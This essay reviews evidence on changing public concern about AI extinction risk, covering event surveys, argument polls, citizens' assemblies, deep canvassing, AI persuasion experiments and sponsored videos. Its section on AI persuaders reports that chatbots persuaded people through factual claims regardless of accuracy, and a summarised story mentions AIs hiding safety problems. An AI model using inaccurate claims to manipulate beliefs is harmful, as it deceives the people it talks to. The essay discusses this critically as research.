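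*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an event attended by about 180 people. Attendees answered an anonymous survey on their phones before and after, and the researchers could match both sets of answers for 89 of them. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of those 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

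Kestin and Soares matched the answers, so we can see the movement in both directions that the Toronto vote did not show. They also asked how much people had heard about the subject before that day.

| Heard about the risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
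| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing at all and must have raised their estimate too, since only 28 of the 29 increases are in the table.

If people change their minds mainly the first time they hear an argument, we would expect both the increased concern among Wilson's readers and the small shifts in Rosenberg and colleagues' collaboration. The drop among the experts is probably best ignored, because it comes from two people.

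The numbers are less exact than they look, though. People chose among seven ranges, such as 40% to 60% or 60% to 80%, and Kestin and Soares calculated the averages from the midpoints. A move from 59% to 61% would therefore count as 20 points, and a move from 41% to 59% would count as zero. The 12-point rise among people who had heard a little comes to nine people moving up by about one range each. The same rounding makes the change in the median, from 50% to 70%, look large. The share of people who put the risk at 40% or higher rose from 57% to 65%.

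Kestin and Soares couldn't match survey responses for 91 people, half of the audience. If none of them changed their estimates, the average rise for everyone in the room was about 3.2 points, half the reported figure. The true average could be higher or lower. Forty people took only the first survey, and some may have left early because they were unimpressed or for unrelated reasons.

There was no control group either, so nobody knows how the same people's answers would have changed after a talk on an unrelated subject. They answered identical questions twice in one evening and could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to report a higher estimate after hearing the case for one, although anonymity would have reduced it. One of the two researchers also gave the talk. The results may still be right, and the paper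 gives enough detail for readers to check most of its conclusions, but someone with less at stake should repeat the study.

People answered the question about earlier exposure only after the event, so the event may have affected their answers. Someone who had just learned a lot might decide they had known only "a little" before, while someone whose view hadn't changed might remember knowing it all already. This could produce part of the pattern in the table even if newcomers were no easier to persuade. Asking the question in the first survey would fix this.

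People also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.3 on a five-point scale overall and by 0.8 among those who had heard a little. Kestin and Soares take the link between changed estimates and greater confidence as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs. That is reasonable, but people can become more confident without becoming better informed. An hour with a fluent advocate would probably make newcomers more confident whether or not the advocate was right, and two skilled skeptics might have made them more confident in the opposite view.

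The arguments each audience heard are a simpler explanation for the rise at Harvard and the fall in Toronto than the difference between a conversation and a debate. Harvard's audience heard one guest argue for the danger, while Toronto's heard two scientists argue against it for half of the evening. Kestin did raise objections at Harvard, but Soares could answer each of them, and airing objections this way could either strengthen or weaken a warning. The events were also almost three years apart, with different questions and different kinds of people. To compare the formats fairly, somebody would have to split one audience at random and send half to each.

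### Who was in the room

The share of matched attendees who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% before Soares spoke to 96% afterward. About six people did not agree at the start and about four did not at the end, a net gain of about two. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%, which may be valuable to a campaign that needs committed supporters.

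In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the same statement. Opinion may have shifted in the two years since, but many unconvinced people probably lived within walking distance of the hall. Four of the 89 were undergraduates. The organizers had publicized the event mainly to the university's arts and sciences community and the bookstore's mailing list, under the title of a book that says everyone will die. People who find that idea silly had a clear reason to stay away.

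A debate with a neutral title probably attracts a more mixed audience. A third of the Toronto audience voted against the motion at the start, so the event reached people who doubted the danger. But they had bought tickets to hear about it, and nearly all of the audience claimed to be open to persuasion. At the San Francisco debate, The Free Press interviewed a 27-year-old who had traveled from Los Angeles to attend, which an indifferent person wouldn't do.

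We can learn almost nothing from these events about people who have never heard of the risk, because the Harvard sample included only one such person. The 15 who had heard a little are the closest substitute, and their shift is encouraging, but they had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. The votes are somewhat more informative about the unconvinced. In Toronto, a large audience with many doubters listened to two leading scientists argue that AI is dangerous and did not move toward them overall.

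The votes are least useful for studying people who already believe in the danger but do nothing, because the votes measure only belief. Someone in that group would have voted for the motion in Toronto both times and counted as unmoved, even if they went home and joined a campaign. They could also have ticked "strongly agree" at Harvard and never thought about it again. Agreeing that the world should treat something as a priority doesn't show what a person will do. Organizers could learn more by asking attendees to rank AI against other issues before the event and a month later. They could also offer attendees something to do on the way out, such as a letter to sign, and count how many do it.

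Events may also have effects that ballots don't record. One person who commented on the Toronto debate thought that winning mattered less than showing that serious people could argue about extinction in public. Shapira makes a similar case for his podcast. If that is right, the debate could have succeeded even though the side warning of extinction lost votes, and it might have affected people who only heard that it had taken place. Finding out would require surveying the surrounding public, which takes much more work than handing out ballots.

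If more people want tickets than an event can seat, the organizers could measure its effect cheaply by drawing lots for the last few hundred seats and surveying the winners and losers a month later. Since chance alone would decide who got in, any difference between the two groups would show the event's effect. But everyone in the draw would have wanted a ticket, so the experiment would still leave out people who didn't care enough to ask for one.

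## Whether counterarguments weaken a warning

Organizers of a truth-seeking event have to let the other side speak. If they also hope to make newcomers worry about AI, the objections may instead leave those newcomers less concerned than before. The events in Toronto and at Harvard differed in too many ways to show how much the objections mattered, but short texts are easier to compare.

### A poll that went the wrong way

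*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a 2024 poll by the research group AI Impacts, which surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one short argument, rated how compelling it was and estimated the likelihood again. The poll used ten real arguments and one control.

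In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. When it removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall.

| | First round, with counterarguments | Main round, without them |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | About 500 |
| Raised their estimate | 17.5% (7 people) | 20% |
| Lowered their estimate | 52.5% (21 people) | 15% |
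| Gave the same estimate | 30% (12 people) | 65% |

The average estimate in the main round rose by only about 1.3 percentage points. Nearly the same share of people became more worried in both rounds, but with counterarguments, far more became less worried and far fewer stayed the same.

If the 28 people who moved in the first round had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur about 1% of the time (sign test), so the fall was probably real. The rise in the main round is less certain. Roughly 100 people went up and 75 went down, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time.

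The test can't show that the counterarguments caused the fall, because AI Impacts didn't randomly assign people to the two versions. It ran one version, found the results confusing and changed it. Something else may have changed too, since 70% of people changed their answers in the first round and only 35% in the main one. AI Impacts found that people changed their answers much more often when they used a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. But that noise would push people in both directions, so it doesn't easily explain why most of them went down.

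### Music and expert opinion

The control argument was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, although AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Readers rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. It worked better as a control on the other measure, ranking third from last at raising estimates.

Some readers may have meant that it was a compelling argument about music. Either way, the ratings are a poor guide to which arguments make people worry. One participant gave an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. The second estimates are more useful, but they may also reflect things other than the argument. Similarly, Field found that experts' views shifted about as much after a neutral article as after a vivid scenario.

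The appeal to expert opinion did worst of all at raising estimates, possibly because the experts' figures were lower than many participants' own. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* says that the median members of expert groups often put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 0.4% to 5%. Poll participants began with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. Someone who says 24% and then learns that experts say 5% or less has good reason to lower their estimate, and even Hubinger's "more than ten per cent" might reassure them.

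The poll suggests that campaigners should be careful about quoting a probability to listeners who may already have a higher one in mind. It doesn't show that people ignore alarmed experts. Respondents' first answers also may not reflect settled beliefs. One reader of the results suspected that people name a higher number than they believe, then move toward whatever figure the experts give.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human behavior escalating dangerously, such as people using AI to develop catastrophic weapons. Arguments about AI as a new and hostile agent came next. Only about 45 people read each argument, so the exact order is not very reliable, but it fits Engagious' advice to talk about human misuse before rogue AI.

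### Mentioning objections and answering them

Research on other subjects may explain the first round. In *Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990), Allen and colleagues found that two-sided messages persuaded people most when they were refutational, meaning that they answered the opposing arguments they raised. One-sided messages, which left out opposing arguments, came second, and messages that raised opposing arguments without answering them came last. The order was consistent across 17 messages and matched an earlier review.

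The list of ten arguments includes "selected counterarguments" but no replies to them, the format that did worst. One argument is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so AI with superior abilities will dominate humans. A counterargument listed under it is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. A reader who had never thought about this would go straight from that counterargument to the second estimate, and might assume that nobody had an answer to it.

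That could explain why estimates fell, but probably not why they fell so much. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, pooled 107 comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages, covering 20,111 people. The average difference was almost exactly zero, partly because some of the two-sided messages answered the objections they raised and others didn't. Those that left objections unanswered were less persuasive than one-sided messages, but by no more than a correlation of 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Either the effect is unusually large for AI, or the estimate from a sample of 40 people was too high.

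O'Keefe and Hoeken also give a reason to doubt that the order Allen and colleagues found will always hold. They calculated that the next comparison of a two-sided and a one-sided message could plausibly favor either one by more than half a standard deviation. Specifying the conditions more narrowly seldom made the results more predictable, for this choice or the others they reviewed. Adding replies to a leaflet is therefore a reasonable bet, but campaigners should still test the leaflet.

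### Three minutes and a leading question

Wilson's pilot seems to show that one-sided texts work far better than anything in the AI Impacts poll. In the pilot, 79% of readers reported more concern after about three minutes, while only 20% of people in the poll's main round raised their estimates.

Wilson recruited 80 of the readers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and gave each of four texts to 25 people. One text summarized experts' worries and another explained how AI can pursue goals too literally. The third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The last was a story in which people gradually lose control. These texts were longer than the AI Impacts arguments, which may explain some of the gap.

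The wording of the question probably accounts for more of the result. Wilson asked whether the reading had affected people's concern and offered three answers for "more concerned" but only one for "less concerned", so readers who wanted to be helpful could easily see which answer Wilson hoped for. Of the 100 readers, 27 chose "slightly more", 31 "moderately more" and 21 "much more", while two chose "less".

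The main problem is that people are bad at reporting how much their views have changed, which a better-balanced set of answers would not have fixed. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found that people often answer such questions by saying what they think now. In one experiment, people read about a Republican state legislator accused of sexual misconduct, and 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him. But as a group they supported him no less than Democrats who read the same profile without the accusation, presumably because few would have voted for him anyway. Among Republicans, 57% said the accusation made no difference, yet it lowered Republican support for him by about two points on a seven-point scale.

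People's own reports pointed in the opposite direction from the experimental result in 12 of 20 comparisons, a figure that *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* leaves unchanged. Some of Wilson's readers may likewise have ticked "more concerned" to say that AI worried them, even if it had worried them just as much before.

Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their current opinion, then asking what they would have said without the information. That method got the direction wrong in only three of the 20 comparisons. When SurveyMonkey tried both methods on concern about COVID, 39% of people said they had become more concerned when asked directly, compared with 17% who had by the two-step measure. If Wilson's figure shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 34%. That is only a guess, since the topics are so different, but it shows how much the wording could matter.

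The pilot and the poll also seem to conflict on the effect of citing experts. Of the people who read Wilson's summary of expert views, 80% said they were more concerned, but the expert argument did worst in the AI Impacts poll. Someone who initially puts the risk at 24% and then reads that most AI researchers give at least a 5% chance of catastrophe might lower that estimate but still feel more concerned because serious people share the worry.

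The story about losing control had the highest average score in the pilot. In it, two people argue about whether to release a powerful AI. One says that safety incidents are becoming rarer, and the other replies that AIs may be getting better at hiding problems. That makes the story partly refutational, so its high score would fit Allen and colleagues' results. But chance could explain the differences between the four texts' scores, and readers also spent the most time on the story.

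### An experiment that would settle it

A researcher could test the explanation for the AI Impacts result by randomly assigning people to four groups. The table uses the argument about elephants and beetles and an invented reply. The last column shows what we would expect from Allen and colleagues' results.

| What people read | Example of what is added | Expected concern |
|---|---|---|
| An article about something else | None | Lowest, or close to it |
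| The argument alone | "Humans dominate other animals because they are more capable. AI will be more capable than humans." | Second highest |
| The argument and an objection | "Elephants are smarter than beetles but haven't wiped them out." | Lower than with the argument alone |
| The argument, the objection and a reply | "Elephants don't want the beetles' land. Humans did want the land of many animals that are now extinct." | Highest |

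The study should use all ten arguments, because a single one could easily give an unusual result. Half of the people who see objections should read them before the argument, because the objections came last in the AI Impacts list and people may have been swayed by whatever they read most recently. Everyone would give one estimate, after reading. Random assignment makes an earlier estimate unnecessary, and asking only once makes it harder for people to guess what the researcher hopes to find.

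If unanswered objections weaken a warning by about a tenth of a standard deviation, the study would need some 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 people, so four groups of that size, or 6,400 people, would cost about $10,000 at the same rate. That is a small sum for a campaign group that already buys advertisements and doesn't know whether they should mention objections.

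Most people who hear a warning about AI will soon hear someone dismiss it, so the researcher should return a week later, show everyone an article by a skeptic and ask the same questions again. Readers who saw only the argument might be persuaded on the first day but change their minds after the skeptic's article, while those who had already seen a good reply to such objections might stay persuaded.

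### When less concern is the right answer

In the discussion so far, a rise in concern has counted as success. That makes sense for a campaigner who is confident the danger is large, but not for anyone who promised the audience an honest inquiry.

Suppose Dana thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She hears an argument that she thinks is three times as likely to survive scrutiny if the danger is real as it would be otherwise, so her odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. Next she hears an objection that she thinks is twice as likely to survive scrutiny if the danger isn't real, so her odds become 3 to 18, or about 14%. A campaigner who measured only the effect of the objection would see her estimate fall by 11 points and might decide to cut the objection. But if Dana has judged both points correctly, 14% is the right estimate, and 25% was too high because she hadn't yet heard the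 objection.

Most of the people who changed their estimates in AI Impacts' first round ended up lower than they started. Even that could be reasonable, because someone who has seen *The Terminator* has probably already allowed for the idea that smarter machines might take over, whereas the point about the elephants may be new. It would be unreasonable for people to become less worried just because someone had raised an objection, however weak. The researcher could test for this by giving some readers a silly objection and checking whether it lowered their estimates as much as a good one.

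The Winton Centre, a group at the University of Cambridge that studied how to communicate evidence, wanted people to make up their own minds "informed by the evidence, not persuaded by the communicator". Its approach was to present benefits and risks, admit uncertainty, say how good the evidence is and correct likely misunderstandings in advance.

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested that approach against ordinary persuasive texts in two randomized experiments in Britain. For COVID vaccines, people trusted the balanced and persuasive texts about equally and were equally willing to get vaccinated after reading either. For a new nuclear power plant, people trusted the balanced text more, but those who read the persuasive one supported nuclear power more strongly. On both subjects, people who started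 out neutral or negative found the balanced text more trustworthy.

Trust matters most among the unconvinced, many of whom suspect that someone is misleading them about AI. They may listen only to a balanced account, even if it worries them less than a one-sided warning would if they believed it. But the nuclear result suggests that campaigners can't count on trust leading to support.

Balance is also harder to achieve for AI than for vaccines. The Winton Centre warns against false balance, which gives a weak case the same weight as a strong one. Large trials show roughly how much weight each side of a vaccine debate deserves, but even the well-informed people in Rosenberg and colleagues' collaboration never came close to agreeing about AI extinction. An organizer who gives each side half the time may therefore overstate one side's case without knowing which. The organizer can at least tell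 the audience how far apart informed people are and let each side answer the other's best objection.

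## Reaching people who would never choose to attend

Indifferent people don't seek out lectures, podcasts or ticketed debates. The people Kestin and Soares surveyed at Harvard had chosen to be there, as had the audience at the Munk Debate. A fairer format or a better speaker would not have changed who attended. Organizers can instead pick an audience at random, talk to people one at a time, or appear in something people already watch.

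### Choosing an audience by lot

For a citizens' assembly or a deliberative poll, organizers invite a sample of the public and ask who is willing to take part. They then hold a lottery among those who say yes, as *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) explains, and often weight it so that the people chosen resemble the population in age, sex and education. Participants in both formats read a balanced briefing and question experts, but an assembly ends with recommendations and a deliberative poll with a second survey.

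Organizers usually pay members. Climate Assembly UK gave each of its 108 members £150 per weekend in 2020. Payment gives indifferent people a reason to come that is unrelated to the subject.

Organizers try to keep the briefing balanced because a one-sided one would undermine the exercise. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a Community Forum on generative AI in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that an advisory committee vetted the material and that every proposal came with arguments for and against. Software ran the video discussions, prompted quiet members to speak and intervened when people were uncivil. Each group then drafted questions for panels of experts with competing views.

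A lottery reduces self-selection but can't remove it, because people can refuse. The table compares Meta's forum with a Swiss assembly that EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, helped run. The Swiss figures come from the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

| Stage | Meta and Stanford, October 2023 | French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
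| Where the organizers looked | YouGov's survey panels, which people choose to join | 7,000 random addresses |
| Answered the first survey | 16,344 | 734 |
| Were willing to take part | 5,476 | 177 |
| Took part | 1,545 of the 3,974 invited | 40, drawn from the willing |

A third of the people YouGov surveyed were willing to attend, and 39% of those invited came. If every willing person had been invited, roughly 13% of those surveyed would have come. In Switzerland, 7,000 letters produced 177 volunteers, or 2.5%. The EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew too little about AI, and those are some of the people an event on AI risk most needs to reach.

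The Swiss lottery corrected part of the problem. University graduates made up 44% of survey respondents, 49% of volunteers and 37.5% of the final group. The organizers balanced age, sex, education and politics, but apparently not interest in AI. They could have, since their survey had asked how familiar people were with it. Reserving ten of the 40 seats for people who knew or cared little about AI would be an easy improvement, if enough of them volunteered.

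### What assemblies on AI have discussed

Members of Meta's forum considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat users, such as whether a chatbot should disclose that it is a bot and whether users should be free to have a romantic relationship with one. Afterwards, the share who said AI had a positive impact was 4 to 9 percentage points higher in each country, rising from 50% to 54% in the United States. Members also learned about AI's faults, and agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States.

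Later events also had practical agendas. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI* describes a 2024 forum on how AI agents should deal with users. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about work, healthcare and housing, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The next month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents at a forum whose partners included Microsoft and Meta. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses if the user had to approve each action.

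None of these events seems to have addressed extinction. The Swiss assembly is the most informative case because its members chose their own topics. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. Yet the assembly's 20 proposals covered subjects such as a federal AI office, retraining, cybercrime and a label for work made by humans. The members came closest to addressing loss of control in their preamble, which called for limits on AI's ability to make decisions on its own and used the slogan "good servant, bad master". On average, they too finished with a more favorable view of AI.

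This evidence is too weak to show that ordinary people lose interest in extinction once they think about AI for four days. The talks in the official account covered how AI works, digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. None dealt with loss of control, so members had little reason to turn a general worry into a proposal. They also had to agree on five issues, which favors topics that most people consider fairly important over one that a few consider overwhelmingly important.

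Some people want an assembly to take on the larger question. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters who stay together can catch a stag, but each will chase a hare if they expect the others to leave. Similarly, countries might prefer to slow down together but keep racing because they don't trust one another. Landemore and Tang think a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, could help build that trust. Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to bring citizen deliberation into international AI governance. Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* reproduces a British petition that cites Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction.

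### From forty people to everyone else

Members of an assembly on extinction would gain nothing by winning, so they would cooperate and, if briefed fairly, seek the truth. *From Clicks to Consensus* cites research finding that such groups deliberate well, can overcome polarization and are hard for elites to manipulate. Campaigners would have to accept that members might hear the best case for the danger and end up less worried.

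The main weakness is that nearly everyone else is absent. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar events worldwide, but calls them resource-intensive, slow and hard to scale. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that a deliberative poll estimates what the public would think if it had studied the question. A politician who acts on the result still has to face a public that has not studied it.

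Ireland dealt with this problem on abortion by holding a referendum after its assembly, which gave every voter a reason to consider the question. Nobody has yet turned AI existential risk into a question that voters could decide in a referendum. Without a vote, organizers depend on news coverage, and a story about 40 people discussing AI is dull. A story about one member might reach more people. For example, a bus driver who arrived thinking the subject was silly could explain what did or didn't change her mind, and viewers who also think it is silly might listen to her more readily than to a professor.

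### Conversations at the door

Canvassers can reach people who would throw away an invitation, since those people only have to open the door. Most canvassers deliver a message and leave. In deep canvassing, canvassers ask for a person's opinion and listen without judging it. They then ask about a relevant experience, describe one of their own, and invite the person to think about how those experiences relate to the opinion.

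David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested the method in *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016). In Miami, 56 canvassers called on 501 voters. They talked with some, chosen at random, about prejudice against transgender people and with the rest about recycling. They asked the first group to recall a time when someone had judged them for being different. These conversations took about ten minutes and made voters warmer toward transgender people for at least three months. The conversations also increased support for a law against discrimination, even after voters had seen opposing arguments.

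In 2020, Kalla and Broockman reported an experiment on immigration that helps explain why this worked. Arguments alone had no effect, but otherwise identical conversations that included an exchange of stories changed attitudes for at least four months. The change was small, at about 0.08 standard deviations.

It is unclear whether the method would work for AI. Nobody has experienced a superintelligence in the way that nearly everyone has felt judged, so a canvasser would need to find an experience that resembles some part of the argument. Someone might describe an insurer whose computer rejected a claim and whose staff could neither explain nor reverse the decision. The canvasser could then ask what would happen if governments and armies worked that way. This would suit the version of the argument in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI much better than the version in which AI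 takes over suddenly.

Deep canvassing is conducted cooperatively, but it isn't a joint inquiry if only the voter is supposed to change their mind. Campaigns could make it more truth-seeking by having canvassers write down any objection they couldn't answer and pass it to someone who has to reply. Deep canvassing is also slow. If a canvasser earns £20 an hour and completes three conversations in that time, each conversation costs about £7, before training and travel.

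### Conversations with an AI

AI systems can hold far more conversations than canvassers can, and they are now better at changing opinions in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., June 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was human. A control group had a neutral chat with an AI instead.

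| Persuader | Shift compared with a neutral chat, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours, and they could win up to £1,000. AI still beat them, mainly because it could say more. It answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

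These results fit poorly with the immigration experiment, in which human persuaders who relied on stories, values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. Rapport may be harder to build in text, or stories may work better against prejudice than on questions of policy. Whether AI could kill everyone is mostly a question of fact, so information might matter more for AI risk than it did in Miami.

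The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people again in September 2026, typically ten months after they had talked. Among them, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave people £1 to keep or donate to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. When the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

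### Whether AI should argue about AI

A campaigner could respond to these results by using a chatbot to persuade the indifferent. The most serious objection is that conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were accurate, and people were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was giving them false ones. A chatbot could presumably persuade people that AI is harmless just as well as it could persuade them that AI is deadly.

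Opponents of regulation could run the same software, probably with more money. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that AI companies could decide which positions their models will argue for. That risk is remote on most subjects but not on AI, because the companies have a large stake in what the public thinks about it. Many people who distrust those companies would also distrust a chatbot's opinion of the danger, whichever side it took.

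It would also look hypocritical to warn people about manipulative machines by secretly using one. A campaign could tell people afterward how much their views had changed and present the conversation as a demonstration, but many would justifiably feel tricked.

An honest version of the chatbot could identify itself as an AI, let people ask their own questions, link to its sources and give the best case on each side. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labeling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, so disclosure may do little to weaken the chatbot's effect. Slower, shorter answers would give people more time to think, but would probably also remove the AI's persuasive advantage over humans. That would be acceptable to anyone who cares more about informing people than persuading them.

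A chatbot doesn't solve the problem of attendance, either. The participants had signed up for paid online studies and earned £2.80 for 14 minutes. People who would never agree to such a conversation might react differently, and a campaign would need a way to start one with them.

### Going where people already are

The nonprofit ControlAI has reached far more people through YouTube creators who already had an audience than through its own channel. The channel's videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on them in April. A video that ControlAI paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science show SciShow got 1.8 million. Those viewers had come for a creator they already liked, so many were probably not looking for a warning about AI.

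Guests on general-interest programs can also reach people who would never choose to attend a debate. On September 18, 2026, WNYC's *On the Media* followed an interview about the extinction debate with a segment on why people find chatbots more convincing than humans. Listeners who had tuned in for media criticism heard about both.

Film can reach even more people, but it is now harder to reach those who wouldn't choose to watch. *The Day After* was broadcast when most households had only a few channels. Today's viewers can always watch something else, and a documentary about AI in a cinema, like a ticketed debate, would reach only people who chose to attend.

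Other campaigners are trying to train new creators. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* is a reporter's account of visiting a month-long AI safety bootcamp that MIRI partly funded. The fellows lived there rent-free and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave the house. The bootcamp teaches people to make videos that compete for attention, but they still have to build an audience, while a sponsor of SciShow gets one immediately.

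Paying creators to reach their audiences can damage trust. WIRED (2026) reported that political groups backing AI were also paying influencers, many of whom don't always disclose who funds them. Fortune (2025) reported that the White House adviser David Sacks had blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Viewers who learned later that a safety group had paid for a favorite creator's warning might believe Sacks. Creators can avoid this by naming the sponsor at the start.

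Viewers can't question the person talking in a video, so it isn't cooperative. It can still be truth-seeking if the creator checks the claims, includes the strongest objection and is free to reach a conclusion the sponsor dislikes. Science educators have some reason to insist on these conditions, since they would lose more than the sponsor if their viewers stopped trusting them.

### What a dollar buys on YouTube

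Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, estimated how cheaply YouTube channels deliver information about AI safety. They multiplied each video's views by its length and by the share of it that people watched, usually about a third. They weighted the result by how important the audience was, how well the video conveyed its message, and how much they themselves agreed with that message. They then divided by the cost, including the creator's time.

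Suppose a ten-minute video costs $10,000 and gets 100,000 views, and people watch a third of it on average. That comes to about 33 minutes of viewing per dollar. An evaluator who gives the audience a weight of 6 and the clarity of the message a weight of 0.5 would report 100 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. If the evaluator raises the audience weight to 12, the figure doubles to 200 with no change in viewing.

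Abramovitch and Chen concluded that good channels deliver 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. The quality weights make that figure unsuitable for judging how well a channel reaches indifferent people. Robert Miles, the best-known creator on the subject, got a weight of 12 for his audience, partly because several people said his videos had led them to work in AI safety. That effect is valuable for recruiting researchers, but counting it gives extra credit for viewers who are already interested. Without the weights, Miles's estimated 31.6 million minutes for $1 million come to about 32 per dollar. That is still about four times the 8 minutes that a dollar of YouTube advertising buys, not counting the cost of making the advertisement.

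Some creators disputed the data. The creator of *The Inside View* said the estimate of his TikTok viewing was too low by a factor of ten, and that people watched only 12% of his most popular podcasts, not a third. Abramovitch invited corrections and defended the general approach. The ranking of particular channels is therefore uncertain, but the broad finding that video is cheap probably still holds.

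Watch time doesn't measure whether a video changed anyone's mind. A minute counts the same whether the viewer was persuaded, already agreed, was distracted, or became more skeptical. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the control group also chatted with an AI, but about something else, and a count of minutes would have treated those chats like the persuasive ones. A follow shows that a viewer wanted more videos, but not what they believed. About 217,000 people watched all of *The Inside View*'s most popular TikTok, and at most 5% of them then followed the account.

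A sponsor could measure persuasion by showing a video to a random half of a survey panel, mixed in with videos on other subjects, and asking everyone a month later which issues matter most to them. Comparing the two halves would show whether the video had any lasting effect on people who hadn't chosen it.

### Cost, depth and lasting effect

The costs below are rough and cover different things. Climate Assembly UK had a budget of £520,000 for several weekends, or nearly £5,000 per member. The canvassing figure uses the wage and pace assumed above, and the AI figure covers only the participant's time.

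| Method | Cost per person | Depth | Evidence of lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Nearly £5,000 | Several days, with experts and opposing views | Opinions change during the event, but the AI events above report no later follow-up |
| Deep canvassing | About £7 | About ten minutes, including personal experience | Three to four months, on prejudice and immigration |
| Conversation with an AI | About £2.80 | About 14 minutes, with many facts | 1.9 points left after about ten months, on British policies |
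| Online video | About $0.30 for ten minutes | No chance to ask questions | None from counts of views or minutes |

None of the evidence of lasting effects concerns extinction, so a campaigner can't simply pick the method with the best results. The choice also depends on why people are indifferent. Ten minutes of video may be enough for people who are unaware of the risk, while a canvasser or an honest chatbot can answer the particular doubts of those who are unconvinced. A canvasser can also ask people who already believe in the danger whether they would act on it.

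An assembly looks far too expensive compared with the others only if its members are the whole audience. If a popular creator filmed one and 1.8 million people watched, as they did the sponsored episode of SciShow, the full cost of £520,000 would come to about 29 pence per viewer. Viewers would explore the issue in less depth than the members, but they would see people who hadn't asked to think about extinction hear both sides and make up their minds. The sponsor couldn't know in advance what those people would decide.
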